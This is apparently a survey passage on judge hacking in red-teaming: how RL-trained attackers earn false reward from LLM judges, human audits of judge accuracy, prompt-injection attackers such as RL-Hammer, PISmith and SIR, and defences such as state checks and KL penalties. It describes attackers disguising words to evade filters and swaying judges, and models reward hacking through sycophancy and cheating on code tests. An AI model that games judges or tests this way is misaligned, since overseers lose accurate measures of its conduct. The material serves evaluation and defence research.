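Some tasks require the attacker to put something specific in its prompt. Suppose the operator adds a filter that blocks any message containing HERON, and a tester wants to know whether the attacker can disguise the word so that the filter misses it but a person can still read it. If the attacker gets full reward whenever the filter finds nothing, the easiest way to earn it is to leave the word out or change one letter. The filter is then right to find nothing, but the attacker is still rewarded.

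The bank's team faced the same problem with detectors for personal information. Each attack had to contain a prescribed value, such as a particular phone number, and the reward depended on how badly the detector missed that value, measured by its token-level confidence. During training, the system checked that the value was present before giving any reward. If the attacker had left it out or substituted other personal information, even a different phone number, the attack got a compliance score of 1 and earned nothing.

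This check uses direct matching, which can reject a value written in unusual characters that a person could still read. The team therefore compared several more flexible checkers on 800 examples written by attackers and 1,200 adapted from a public dataset. "Missed" is the share of examples containing the value in which the checker failed to find it, and "Wrongly found" is the share of examples without the value in which the checker reported finding it.

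| Checker | Attacker-written: missed | Attacker-written: wrongly found | Public: missed | Public: wrongly found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier language-model checker | 11.0% | 13.5% | n/a | n/a |
| Image transcription, then matching | 19.0% | 5.0% | 8.3% | 3.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.5% | 3.0% | 1.7% | 2.2% |
| TypeSafe Jev | 3.0% | 2.5% | 2.0% | 1.5% |

The attacker earns false reward when a checker wrongly finds the value. If the checker misses a value that is there, it denies reward to a well-disguised attack, which is what the tester wants the attacker to learn to write. Opus and Jev made fewer errors of both kinds than the other checkers on both sets. Even a 2.5% error rate could matter, though, if the attacker often leaves the value out and real evasions are rare.

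An attacker can also earn reward by including the required output in its prompt and getting the target to repeat it. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), an attacker learned to do this when it could choose both the prompt and the text the target had to produce.

### When the testing system fails

A blank reply doesn't contain a refusal, so a poorly designed testing system may count it as a success. If 1% of code-word prompts produce a leak and another 3% time out and return blanks, three out of four recorded successes are blanks, even if the judge makes no mistakes on real replies. The attacker might also learn to cause timeouts, for example by asking for extremely long answers.

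A guardrail can create false wins in the same way. If it lets messages through whenever its checking service is down, every attack during an outage looks like a successful bypass. The bank's team lists both this and scorers that count correct refusals as wins among the ways a reward can overstate an attacker's success. When they checked early evaluations by hand, they found that recorded wins could exceed confirmed bypasses, but they don't report by how much.

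The system fails closed, giving the attacker no credit if the target returns an empty response or if the system can't read the scorer's output. In either case, the attack gets a compliance score of 1, and the system removes it from the update and records it separately.

The system removes an attack from its group when the measurement fails, because a failed measurement gives no evidence of the attack's quality. A reward of zero would penalise a prompt that might have worked, and it would lower the group's average, giving the other attacks too much credit. The system also leaves out groups that are too small or whose rewards are almost identical.

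Another rule deliberately gives partial credit. Some targets have a filter that blocks suspicious requests before the model sees them. The attacker earns nothing for a blocked request, but can earn partial credit for one that passes the filter and gets a response, which helps it learn to get past the filter. However, a harmless question would pass too, so partial credit is useful only if the scorer also checks that the attacker is still pursuing the goal.

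### Text that reaches the judge

A judge that reads the attacker's prompt can be influenced by it. For example, the attacker might claim that the secret has already come out in the conversation, and the judge may then interpret a vague reply from the target as confirmation. The attacker doesn't need to plan this. If such wording happens to raise the score, training makes it more common.

Showing the judge only the target's completion makes it harder for the attacker to influence the judge with its own text, but not impossible, because the target may quote or summarise that text. The attacker then has to find wording that the target will repeat and that affects the judge.

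In the mathematics experiments, a model that wrote directly to a judge could easily sway it. One judge that Lyu and colleagues tested accepted a single punctuation mark as a correct answer to 63% of problems. On ordinary answers, this judge was more accurate than the model its developers built it from (97.9% against 93.3%). Yet it was exploited in all three training runs on hard problems, compared with one of three for the original model. High accuracy on ordinary replies is therefore weak evidence that a judge will correctly score replies shaped by an attacker.

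Larger judges may be harder to fool. In *RLSR* (2025), models trained on reasoning tasks quickly learned to fool small judges with deceptive formatting and misleading calculations, but not GPT-4o. However, a strong judge could check the answers to those tasks. In a red-teaming study, even a strong judge may not know whether a convincing technical answer is true, as the experiments with deliberate fakes showed.

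### Error, selection and learning

A false success can be an ordinary mistake by the judge, a mistake selected by repeated sampling, or one the attacker has learned to cause, and each explanation needs different evidence.

A careful reader can show that a judge makes mistakes by finding some, but estimating how often it makes them requires labelling a random sample of replies, including ones the judge rejected. The 274 cases from the bank's study show that Opus made mistakes, but not how often. The team notes that a scoring error doesn't necessarily mean the attacker has learned to exploit it.

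Repeated sampling adds false successes, as extra turns in a conversation do, even if the judge's error rate stays the same. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that, at a false-pass rate of 1%, 50 attempts per goal would make 39.5% of goals look successful even if every reply was a failure. They suggest testing the original requests with the same number of attempts as the attack to show how much of the result comes from extra attempts alone.

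Sampling many replies per request can greatly raise the measured success rate. In one experiment, researchers sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 without any attack. With one reply per request, all three evaluators reported a success rate of zero. With 100 replies per request, the rate was 100% when they searched for refusal phrases, 80% with a trained classifier and 50% with Qwen3-30B. An informal reading of the replies put it at about 42%. Repeated sampling had found both real failures by the target and replies that the evaluators wrongly counted as successes.

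A search that stops at the first apparent success is particularly likely to stop at a false positive. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024) had to filter out common false positives, such as very short replies and replies that only restated the request.

Sampling fresh replies to the winning prompt can help distinguish a lucky prompt from one that reliably fools the judge. In the code-word case, a lucky prompt should get another false pass on only about 2% of fresh replies. If a reader finds that the judge wrongly passes 20% of them, the prompt is probably causing the errors. Running the judge again on the original reply is a weaker test, because the judge may repeat its mistake.

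Even a prompt that reliably fools the judge doesn't show that training taught the attacker to write such prompts, because it might have been a lucky find among thousands. To show learning, a tester has to sample fresh prompts from the attacker before and after training, using the same goals and number of attempts, and have people label the replies without knowing which version of the attacker wrote the prompts. The tester can then compare the share of failed attacks that the judge wrongly counts as successes. Precision isn't suitable because it also falls when the target leaks less often, even if this share stays the same.

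A rise in the false-pass rate from 2% to 20% is easy to detect, because 100 labelled failures from each attacker would contain about 2 and 20 false passes respectively. A rise from 2% to 3% increases the reward from errors by half, but an 80% chance of detecting it would require roughly 3,800 labelled failures from each attacker.

The tester should also label replies from several points in training, because the attacker may switch tricks. In six runs, Lyu and colleagues started from a model they had trained to produce two known flaws. In four of these runs, the flaw that the starting model produced more often became dominant first. In three of those four, the other flaw, which the judge accepted more readily, had replaced it by the end.

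A second judge can help identify suspicious successes, but its agreement doesn't prove they are real. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026), tricks learned against the two larger judges from one model family partly fooled a judge from another family, while tricks learned against the smallest hardly fooled it. If a second judge accepts most of an attacker's successes, someone still has to read a sample to check whether the target showed the behaviour or the two judges made the same mistake.

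## How often do judges and people disagree about red-teaming successes?

When people reviewed replies that a judge had counted as successful attacks, they confirmed 94% of them in one 2026 study and apparently about 22% in another. The two studies used different judges, attacks and definitions of a harmful reply, so the judges alone may not explain the gap.

### Near-chance accuracy on 6,642 replies

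The lower figure comes from *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), which used 100 of HarmBench's 400 requests to test attacks on four open-weight models (Gemma 3 1B, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3 32B). It used five attacks: repeated sampling with the plain request, GCG, Geisler and colleagues' judged version of GCG, Best-of-N with up to 10,000 tries per request, and PAIR. In PAIR, a second language model keeps revising a prompt after seeing the target's reply and a judge's feedback.

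A fine-tuned version of StrongREJECT scored every reply from 0 to 1, and people read only those that scored above 0.5. The team labelled 2,370 replies, and outside labellers did another 4,272. Labellers saw the original request and the reply, and rated the reply from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance). A rating of 3 or more counted as harmful. The team reviewed 90 of the labelling assignments and found 95% agreement on whether replies were harmful.

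Some of the paper's figures are inconsistent. The two batches add up to 6,642, the total in the abstract, but a later passage gives 6,442. More seriously, the paper reports 1,437 harmful replies as 78% of the total and 5,205 harmless ones as 22%. The percentages are probably swapped, because the paper also notes that the number of replies falls as the rating rises from 1 to 5. In that case, about 22% of the replies that StrongREJECT passed were really harmful. If the counts are swapped instead, the figure is 78%.

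The team then tested four other judges on these replies: Aegis-Guard, the HarmBench classifier, JailJudge and Llama Guard 3. They measured accuracy on 2,746 replies, half harmful and half harmless for each combination of attack and target, so random guessing would score 50%. Three of the judges scored 51%, 54% and 59% overall. Accuracy also varied between targets. On replies to the plain request, the HarmBench classifier was right 45% of the time for Llama 3.1 8B and 58% for Gemma 3 27B.

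A stricter or looser pass mark wouldn't have helped much. The team measured this with AUROC, the probability that a judge scores a randomly chosen harmful reply above a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing would give 0.5. For JailJudge on Llama 3.1 8B, AUROC ranged from 0.48 on replies to the judged version of GCG to 0.64 on replies to ordinary GCG.

Average accuracy was 70% on the 41 requests that were easiest to judge, compared with 57% on all 100 (the paper also gives this figure as 53%). The team chose those 41 using the same labels it used to measure accuracy, so accuracy on new replies would probably be lower.

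### What the coin flip describes

The paper concludes that judges do little better than chance in adversarial safety evaluations. This finding applies to contested cases rather than all completions, because the test covered only replies that StrongREJECT had already passed. That selection left out the plain refusals that almost any judge would classify correctly.

Suppose attacks on the code-word target produce 10,000 replies, and a first judge passes 300 of them. A second judge correctly classifies 99% of the 9,700 rejected replies but only 55% of the 300 passed ones. Its overall accuracy is 97.7%, yet it is close to chance on the passed replies, which are the ones a tester would want it to check. A judge can therefore do very well in an ordinary validation test and still be almost useless for confirming another judge's successes.

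The human labels also measure compliance rather than correctness. Labellers could rate a reply as harmful even if its instructions would fail in practice, so a target that gave FALCON as the code word would count as complying. If success requires a correct answer, the share of real successes could be even lower than 22%. However, a rating of 3 covers partial answers with caveats, so a judge that rejects one may be applying a stricter criterion rather than misreading the reply.

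### Harm during optimisation

The team also checked whether replies became more harmful as an attack was optimised. Human-rated harm stayed roughly flat, judge scores didn't rise consistently, and the replies didn't get easier to judge. The paper suggests the attacks may be optimising for noise in the judge's scores.

The flat share of harmful replies doesn't rule out real progress, because people rated only replies that had passed StrongREJECT. Suppose 1% of replies pass early in a search and 40% pass later, and 22% of the passing replies are harmful each time. The true success rate rises from 0.22% to 8.8%, but the share of labelled replies that are harmful stays at 22%. In an appendix, the team gives a more convincing explanation: optimisation mainly stops the target from refusing. StrongREJECT had already removed most refusals, so little of that improvement could show up in the labelled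 replies.

The study also compares attacks by how much they use a judge. It lists PAIR among those that don't use judge feedback, despite having just described PAIR as using it. This makes the group a poor baseline for measuring the effect of optimising against a judge.

### When the best attack becomes the worst

The team corrected each reported success rate by multiplying it by the judge's precision. In one setting, this moved Best-of-N from the highest to the lowest success rate among the attacks compared.

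This correction may lower Best-of-N's success rate too much. The reported rate counts a request as broken if the judge passes any reply to it, while precision is the share of individual passes that are real successes. If precision is 22% and the judge passes one reply to a request, there is a 22% chance that the request really succeeded. If it passes 20 replies and its errors are independent, the chance that at least one is real is over 99%. But if the judge tends to misread all 20 for the same reason, the extra passes raise the chance only a little above 22%.

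The paper's curves show that a real success becomes more likely as the number of passed replies grows, and the team recommends collecting several passed replies for each request. The reversal is good evidence that a single passed reply from Best-of-N is a poor sign of a real success, but weaker evidence that Best-of-N finds fewer real successes than the other attacks.

### Why other human checks look better

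In *Break Me If You Can* (2026), three language models voted on each reply, using the HarmBench classifier's prompt. Here too, people read only the replies that had passed, and they confirmed 94.2% as harmful. The voting may explain little of the difference, because the attack was also different and nobody has run both judging systems on the same replies.

*PISmith*, which trains its attacker with reinforcement learning, had two people label 200 cases without seeing the verdicts of the judge, GPT-4o-mini. They agreed with each other every time and with the judge on 98% of cases. In the other four, the judge counted the attack as a success, while the annotators considered the success partial or ambiguous. The task was prompt injection, where a successful attack usually makes the target print a recognisable message instead of answering the user, so judging success takes less interpretation.

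The paper describes those four cases as an upper bound of 2% on the judge's false-positive rate. But the 2% is a share of all 200 cases, and a false-positive rate should be a share of only the failed attacks. If 150 of the attacks had really succeeded, the judge would have wrongly counted 4 of the 50 failures as successes, or 8%.

GPT-4o-mini did much worse on a different task in *ATTCK-R* (2026), which studies attacks spread over long conversations. Two doctoral students in cybersecurity labelled 300 conversations for policy violations and settled their disagreements by discussion. Against their final labels, GPT-4o-mini had an F1 score of 66% and the open-weight gpt-oss-20b had 86%. F1 combines precision with the share of real violations caught.

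The team estimates that its judge wrongly passes 12% of failures and misses 15% of successes, and concludes that this changes the measured ASR by only about 2.5 percentage points. At those error rates, however, the reported ASR minus the true one is

$$0.12-0.27\times\text{true ASR}.$$

The judge's false positives and false negatives partly cancel out, but the measured attack success rate (ASR) stays within 2.5 percentage points of the true ASR only if the true ASR is between about 35% and 54%. At the start of training, when the attacker might succeed 1% of the time, the judge's labels would give an ASR of 12.7%.

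*AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) is unusual because people checked both the replies that an automated evaluator counted as jailbreaks and those it rejected. They read 400 replies, balanced between the two groups. The evaluator wrongly counted 2.3% of the harmless replies as jailbreaks and missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks.

| Study | Source of the verdicts | What people read | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
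| *A Coin Flip for Safety* | StrongREJECT | 6,642 passed replies | About 22% harmful, going by the counts |
| *Break Me If You Can* | Vote of three language models | Passed replies | 94.2% harmful |
| *PISmith* | GPT-4o-mini | 200 cases | 98% agreement |
| *ATTCK-R* | Language-model judge | 300 conversations | 12% of failures passed, 15% of successes missed |
| *AI Security Leaderboard* | Automated evaluator | 400 passed and failed replies | 2.3% of failures passed, 23.6% of successes missed |

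Error rates vary across these judges. *How Real is Your Jailbreak?* (2026) reports a manual analysis in which GPT-4-based evaluation overstated attack success by an average of 27%.

People can agree well when the question is narrow. In *JailMeter* (2026), three annotators decided whether replies fully answered a harmful request. Their Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.86 out of a possible 1 on 100 examples. The annotators in *ATTCK-R* found it harder to agree on whether a violation was mild or severe.

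### Real successes that judges miss

A judge that misses real successes makes the target look safer than it is. It also gives the attacker no reward for them, so training may move away from attacks that work.

*Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the style of a reply affects these misses. A language model rewrote 50 harmful and 50 harmless replies from an existing human-labelled set as bullet points, formal news or stories. When people labelled the rewritten replies, their labels matched the original ones in 99% to 100% of cases, so the changes in style had almost no effect on human judgements.

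The story style made the most difference. The table shows the share of harmful replies that each judge missed and the share of harmless ones it wrongly counted as successful attacks.

| Judge | Missed: original | Missed: story | Wrongly passed: original | Wrongly passed: story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 12% | 36% | 22% | 14% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 50% | 70% | 10% | 4% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 4% | 2% | 12% | 18% |
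| WildGuard | 2% | 12% | 12% | 6% |

The HarmBench classifier's miss rate rose the most, by 24 percentage points. That is 12 more misses among 50 harmful replies, so the exact size of the increase is uncertain. Three of the four judges became less likely to call any story harmful, so they also labeled fewer harmless replies as harmful. Llama Guard 3 became more likely to call stories harmful. Formatting replies as bullet points slightly improved all four judges' accuracy.

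A difference like this can change what the attacker learns in training. Suppose two code-word prompts each produce a leak 10% of the time, but the first prompt's leaks appear in plain sentences and the second's in stories. If the judge misses 12% of the leaks in plain sentences and 36% of those in stories, the first prompt earns an average reward of 0.088 from real leaks and the second earns 0.064. The attacker will tend to favour the first, although both work equally well.

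A single miss can have a larger effect. If one prompt in a group of eight produces a leak and the judge misses it, GRPO gets no signal from that group. If the judge also marks a harmless reply as a leak, the prompt that produced that reply gets the large advantage of a lone success, and training makes the prompt that really worked less likely.

Style can also distort comparisons between targets. *Comparison requires valid measurement* gives an example in which two systems are equally safe, but the judge's error rates differ between them, so the expected measured ASR is 46% for one and 60% for the other. A target that often answers in stories could look safer in the same way.

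The share of jailbreaks that evaluators miss also varies by subject. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, the evaluator missed 33% of the real jailbreaks in biology, compared with 11.4% in cybersecurity. These figures come from a sample balanced between attacks the evaluator judged successful and attacks it judged unsuccessful. In ordinary testing, failed attacks usually far outnumber successes, so the share missed could be higher unless the team reweighted the sample.

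### Checks on trained attackers

*Tree-Based Dialogue Reinforced Policy Optimization for Red-Teaming Attacks* (Guo, Oroojlooy and colleagues, 2025) uses one judge for training and another for evaluation. The attacker tries four messages at each turn, for up to five turns, and drops branches that are badly formatted or off topic. During training, a small classifier called HarmAug-Guard scores replies for harm, and the reward is 1 if any reply scores above 0.5 and 0 otherwise. For evaluation, GPT-4o rates replies from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counts as success.

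When GPT-4o judged the attacks, the average success rate across 12 targets rose from about 37% after supervised fine-tuning to 81.5% after reinforcement learning. Because GPT-4o is a different judge from HarmAug-Guard, this rise is evidence that most of what the attacker learned was not specific to HarmAug-Guard's mistakes. Some of the successes may still be false, because the two judges may share mistakes.

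The concern about HarmAug-Guard is reasonable. In the team's comparison of possible reward models, HarmAug-Guard wrongly flagged 27% of the harmless requests in JailbreakBench, more than the other three classifiers did. The team chose it anyway because it was fast and did well on other measures. The JailbreakBench test used requests rather than the target model's replies, so the error rate during training may have been quite different.

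Three of the authors checked GPT-4o's ratings against their own on 132 exchanges from 30 conversations and found a Cohen's kappa of 0.747. If the labels were yes or no and split evenly, this would mean about 87% agreement, or about 17 disagreements. Kappa doesn't measure whether GPT-4o was too lenient or too strict. The check also didn't cover HarmAug-Guard, so we can't use it to estimate how many of the rewarded attacks were real successes.

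Padmakumar and colleagues report finding no significant examples of reward hacking when they trained on many goals with generated rubrics. Early experiments with a single goal and one of garak's detectors as the reward produced simpler attacks and more reward hacking. Varied rubrics may make it harder for one trick to earn reward on every goal. However, the paper doesn't support this comparison with human-labelled error rates, and the two setups differed in more than the judge.

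### Judging the same replies twice

Burzyński and colleagues measured how much their results depended on the choice of judge. They took 1,024 replies that their trained attackers had elicited from Gemma 4 31B and gpt-oss-120b, half from each. Gpt-oss-120b, which had supplied the training reward, scored the replies twice, and five other models scored them once each, all using the same rubric.

| Judge compared with the first gpt-oss-120b run | Same score | Same pass or fail verdict |
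|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, second run | 81.6% | 92.9% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 68.3% | 89.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.4% | 88.6% |
| Kimi K3 | 69.2% | 86.0% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 68.6% | 85.3% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 58.7% | 77.7% |

Even with its temperature set to zero, the original judge reversed 7.1% of its verdicts. It changed its score for 18.4% of replies, which would be about 12 in a training group of 64. Some of the disagreement between models therefore probably comes from individual judges being inconsistent.

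The rest seems to depend partly on which model wrote the replies. Most of the five other judges gave Gemma's replies full marks more often than gpt-oss-120b did, but all five were stricter than gpt-oss-120b on its own replies. We would expect this if gpt-oss-120b favours its own writing. Burzyński and colleagues advise treating the success rates against gpt-oss-120b as upper estimates.

DeepSeek was the strictest judge, mostly because it rejected technical answers as unrealistic. In some cases, it identified a specific error that gpt-oss-120b had missed. It also wrote more reasoning on 70% of the replies, and the team hypothesizes that this helped it find errors. No human experts checked the answers, so the comparison can't show which judge was right.

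### When judges make the same mistakes

*ShallowDefend* (2026) found that judges' verdicts on jailbreaks were only moderately correlated, and that the judges disagreed on a substantial share of replies. On some behaviours in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the judges were nearly unanimous but consistently disagreed with the human labels. Their average scores didn't clearly match human ratings either.

The coin-flip paper also examines replies that all but one of the judges misclassified. Three judges with overall accuracies of 51% to 59% were right on only 17% to 30% of these replies. The paper concludes that some replies are difficult for judges in general.

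Shared leniency could produce the same pattern. If four judges each passed 80% of replies at random, each would be right half the time on a balanced set. Whenever three were wrong, the reply would almost certainly be harmless, because the judges seldom reject anything, and the fourth would be right only 21% of the time. The judges in the study may have misunderstood the same replies or just passed too many. Either way, adding another judge of the same kind wouldn't help much.

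Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured shared errors more directly. Across ten language-model judges, the average correlation between the errors of any two was 0.21. The usual formula for the number of independent judges that $n$ correlated ones are worth is

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho},$$

where $\rho$ is the average correlation. Ten judges with $\rho=0.21$ are worth about 3.5, which matches the paper's figure. Adding more would help less and less, since even an unlimited number would be worth fewer than five. In up to 28% of the paper's comparisons, one system looked significantly better only because the analysis ignored the shared errors.

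Choosing more accurate judges or models from different companies may not solve the problem. Hossain and colleagues found stronger dependence among the accurate frontier judges they tested, including judges from different providers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found more correlated errors among accurate models, and among models that shared a developer or base architecture.

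Different types of judge can make the same errors too. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with decision models, including Jev from the Commonwealth Bank study. The language models repeated nearly all of Jev's confident errors. However, the comparison used general rubric-scoring tasks rather than attacks, and in the bank's own test Jev still rejected many of Opus's false wins.

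Voting can even make the result worse. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the best single judge outperformed the whole panel because the weaker judges' correlated votes diluted its verdict. But identifying the best judge requires reliable labels for at least some of the replies.

### Human labels during training

No published study seems to plot an RL-trained attacker's reward alongside human-verified success over the course of training. *A Coin Flip for Safety* comes closest, because it tracks human ratings of attacks over the course of optimisation. But those attacks search for individual prompts instead of training an attacker, and the ratings exclude every reply that StrongREJECT rejected.

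*REPRO* (2026), which uses an evolutionary search to improve attack prompts, reports success rates of 100% as scored by its own judge. It says that these rates are specific to that judge and that the share an independent check would find false is still unknown.

Most checks on trained attackers come at the end of training, so even the 98% agreement in *PISmith* doesn't show whether the judge's false-pass rate changed as the attacker learned.

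## How can judge hacking be prevented, and caught when it happens?

Judge hacking is usually easiest to deal with before training, when the trainer can still change what earns reward. Later, the trainer can only limit what the attacker learns or find out how much of its success is real.

### A stricter judge

A strict rubric for the code-word goal would include the word, HERON, and list replies that don't count, such as decoy words and unrelated faults. It could also require the judge to quote the part of the reply that reveals the word, so that a short program can check that the quotation appears in the reply.

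A stricter rubric can slow training because it rejects more real leaks. In the earlier example, 10,000 prompts produced 100 leaks, and the judge passed 90 of them along with 198 harmless replies. Suppose a stricter rubric cuts the false-pass rate from 2% to 0.2% but also cuts the share of leaks caught from 90% to 70%. Precision rises from 31% to 78%, but the share of 64-prompt groups in which at least one real leak earns reward falls from 44% to 36%, so training slows down. A rubric also excludes only the mistakes its writers anticipated.

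Hiding the attacker's prompt from the judge removes one potentially large source of mistakes. In *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails*, Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train an attacker, RL-Hammer, to write prompt injections. GPT-4o-mini detected 85% of them. When the attacker was also rewarded for evading GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o-mini detected none of its injections, which still worked 97% of the time. GPT-4o-mini was detecting attacks rather than scoring replies, but a success judge that reads the attacker's text may be just as easy to mislead.

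If the judge can't see the prompt, a program has to reject attempts whose prompt already contains HERON. The attacker's persuasion can still reach the judge if the target quotes it in its reply.

### Checking the event itself

When the behaviour is an action, a program can often replace the judge. In the earlier example, an agent might email HERON to an outside address. Instead of having a judge read the agent's reply, the trainer could use a program to parse the agent's call to the email tool or look in the recipient's inbox.

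| What happens | Judge reads the reply | Program parses the tool call | Program checks the inbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent claims to have sent HERON but sends nothing | May pass | Fails | Fails |
| The agent tries to send HERON, but the mail server rejects the message | May pass | Passes | Fails |
| HERON arrives | Probably passes | Passes | Passes |
| The word arrives spelled backwards | May pass | Fails | Fails |

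RL-Hammer's reward is of the second kind. A string parser checks whether the target called the intended tool with the correct parameters. The attacker earns 1 if the call is correct and its own output follows a required format, and 0 otherwise. A convincing reply without the correct call therefore earns 0, but the parser doesn't check what effect the call had.

An exact check makes rewards sparse because randomly sampled attacks almost never trigger a specific tool call with the right parameters, as Chen, Zhang and Tramer note in *Learning to Inject* (2026). They add a learned reward that scores candidates by comparison. This gives the optimiser a signal to learn from, but it also reintroduces a learned scorer that can be wrong.

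Wen and colleagues made the reward less sparse without using a learned scorer. Plain GRPO reached about 60% success against Llama-3.1-8B but stayed near zero against well-defended models, so they trained the attacker against an easy and a hard target at once, with partial reward for succeeding against only one. Partial credit can mislead an attacker even when a program awards it without error. When Wen and colleagues also tried a small bonus for correct formatting alone, the attacker learned to format its output but seldom succeeded.

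*PISmith* also uses a reward of 1 or 0 but changes how the attacker learns from it. It replaces the KL penalty with a bonus for varied output, which applies only when the attacker's entropy falls below a cap and grows when successes are rare. It also multiplies the advantage of each successful prompt by

$$\gamma(\bar r)=1+(\gamma_{\max}-1)\,\frac{\tau-\bar r}{\tau}\qquad\text{when }\bar r<\tau,$$

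where $\bar r$ is the average reward and $\tau$ is a threshold above which the multiplier is 1. With $\gamma_{\max}=5$ and $\tau=0.25$, one success in eight gets three times its usual advantage. Against a defended eight-billion-parameter model, average single-attempt success on 13 benchmarks was 5% with plain GRPO, 57% with the entropy bonus alone, 9% with the multiplier alone and 87% with both.

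This multiplier is safer when a program checks for success than when a judge does. When successes are rare, a larger share of the apparent ones are false. At the 31% precision in the earlier example, more than two-thirds of the successes it amplified would be false. GPT-4o-mini judged the 13 benchmarks, so the 87% figure depends on its accuracy.

*PISmith* also includes tests on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent works with simulated email, banking, travel and chat tools. Success there depends on changes in the environment, so the agent must choose the right tool and fill in details such as the exact amount of a transfer.

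*SIR* (Xiong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to agents that operate a whole computer. It searches for attacks without training an attacker. A language model writes an attack, analyzes why it failed, and adds the lessons to a shared library for later attempts. Programs judge each attack by inspecting the machine's files, services and permissions. An attack counts only if the same run achieves the attacker's goal and completes the user's own task.

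| Method | What counts as success | Target | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL-Hammer | Correct tool call | GPT-4o | 98% |
| RL-Hammer | AgentDojo's check | GPT-4o | 51% |
| RL-Hammer | AgentDojo's check | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 26% |
| PISmith | AgentDojo's check | GPT-4o-mini | 62% in one attempt, 78% within ten |
| PISmith | AgentDojo's check | GPT-5-nano | 24% in one attempt, 38% within ten |
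| SIR | Machine state, with the user's task also done | Claude Opus 4.6 | 54% within ten attempts |
| SIR | Machine state, with the user's task also done | Claude Opus 4.8 | 24% within ten attempts |
| SIR | Machine state, with the user's task also done | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 28% within ten attempts |

Each rate is a share of a benchmark's test cases, and the cases differ between benchmarks, so the rates can't be used to rank the methods. For example, RL-Hammer's rate on GPT-4o fell from 98% to 51% partly because the tasks were harder and partly because the check was different. Broader training data raised PISmith's single-attempt rate on GPT-5-nano from 24% to 52%, so the target's defences had not capped the rate at 24%.

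SIR's results cover only 50 cases per target. The 95% intervals are roughly 14% to 37% for Opus 4.8 and 17% to 42% for Gemini, so the results can't show which of the two is more vulnerable. SIR's success rates on all three targets are still well above those of the benchmark's fixed, handwritten attack, which succeeded on 16%, 4% and 0% of cases. SIR had up to ten attempts per case, but when a reliable program checks for success, extra attempts don't accumulate false passes as they would with a noisy judge.

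### What a state check misses

A state check covers only the part of the environment that the program inspects. If the agent repeats HERON in its reply, the outside inbox stays empty and the program records a failure. The same happens if the agent posts the word on a website that the program doesn't check.

The program also can't determine why the state changed. An agent might delete the wrong file by accident while doing the user's task. Running the same tasks without an attack would show how often this happens. A poorly designed check can also reward an attack when the agent only repeats the injected text. For example, if that text contains HERON and tells the agent to forward the whole message, the word reaches the inbox without the agent revealing anything. The system also needs a fail-closed rule so that an environment crash doesn't count as a success.

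A failed attack is ambiguous too, because the agent may have resisted it or been unable to carry it out. Wen and colleagues tested agents' ability to carry out the attacker's instructions on AgentDojo by giving them as ordinary user requests. GPT-4o completed 63% of them and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 40%. RL-Hammer's attack success rates of 51% on GPT-4o and 26% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet are therefore closer to the maximum than they look. A more capable agent could have a higher attack success rate without being any easier to persuade.

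Requiring the user's task to succeed leaves out attacks that do damage but disrupt the user's work. This made little difference in SIR's experiments, where 87.5% to 100% of the runs that achieved the attacker's goal also completed the user's task. The lowest figure fits only Gemini's results, in which 14 of 16 successful attacks also completed the user's task, so counting all 16 would raise its rate from 28% to 32%. Rewarding an attack only when both goals are met also requires more access. As Chen and colleagues note, an attacker can often see whether its action happened, but can realistically check whether the user's task succeeded mainly in a test environment that the attacker or developer controls.

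### Holding the attacker back

A program can't check for most target behaviours, so the trainer may have to rely on an imperfect judge. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) compared several ways to limit reward hacking in ordinary chat and coding models, not red-teaming attackers. A learned reward model scored the replies, and the team measured how much training increased sycophancy (agreeing with users at the expense of accuracy), padding, and cheating on coding tests. The table gives some of their results for Llama-3.1-8B.

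| Training | Sycophancy | Helpfulness score | Cheating on code | Solved held-out tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.1% | 44.8 | 3.8% | 31.6% |
| PPO | 67.6% | 79.2 | 56.9% | 37.1% |
| PPO with a KL penalty | 53.8% | 70.1 | 43.7% | 34.8% |
| Average of several reward models | 49.8% | 66.9 | 40.6% | 36.5% |
| Reward model retrained on known exploits | 43.1% | 70.4 | 32.3% | 36.8% |
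| Trained detector | 36.4% | 78.6 | 18.4% | 38.4% |

The KL penalty prevented about 40% of the rise in sycophancy and 25% of the rise in cheating, but it also reduced the gain in helpfulness by about a quarter. This trade-off is expected because the penalty applies to any change from the starting model, good or bad.

In red-teaming, the penalty applies equally to real leaks and false passes. In the first section's example of 1,000 prompts, a third of the passes were false both before and after training, and no choice of $\beta$ would have changed that. A weak penalty can increase the share of false passes when one trick is very reliable. Suppose one prompt always fools the judge, another causes a real leak half the time, and the reference model writes both equally often. The ideal attacker writes the first prompt $e^{0.5/\beta}$ times as often as the second, which is 2.7 times at $\beta=0.5$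 and about 150 times at $\beta=0.1$.

Wen and colleagues found that even a KL weight of 0.01 made attacks noticeably worse, so they removed the penalty. Removing it is easier to justify when a program checks the tool call. They also applied RL-Hammer to jailbreaking, where the HarmBench classifier judged the replies, and reported success rates of 99% on GPT-4o and 97% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Those two figures need a human audit much more than the tool-call results do, because no such program confirmed them.

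Early stopping limits judge hacking by ending training before the attacker relies mainly on the judge's mistakes, but it is hard to know when to stop. Beigi and colleagues plotted the learned reward against true performance and found a different pattern in each setting. With sycophancy, the two rose together for a long time before diverging. With padding, true performance peaked early and then declined. With code, it collapsed abruptly once the model discovered how to exploit the tests. The reward kept rising in every case, so a trainer who watched only the reward would not have known when to stop.

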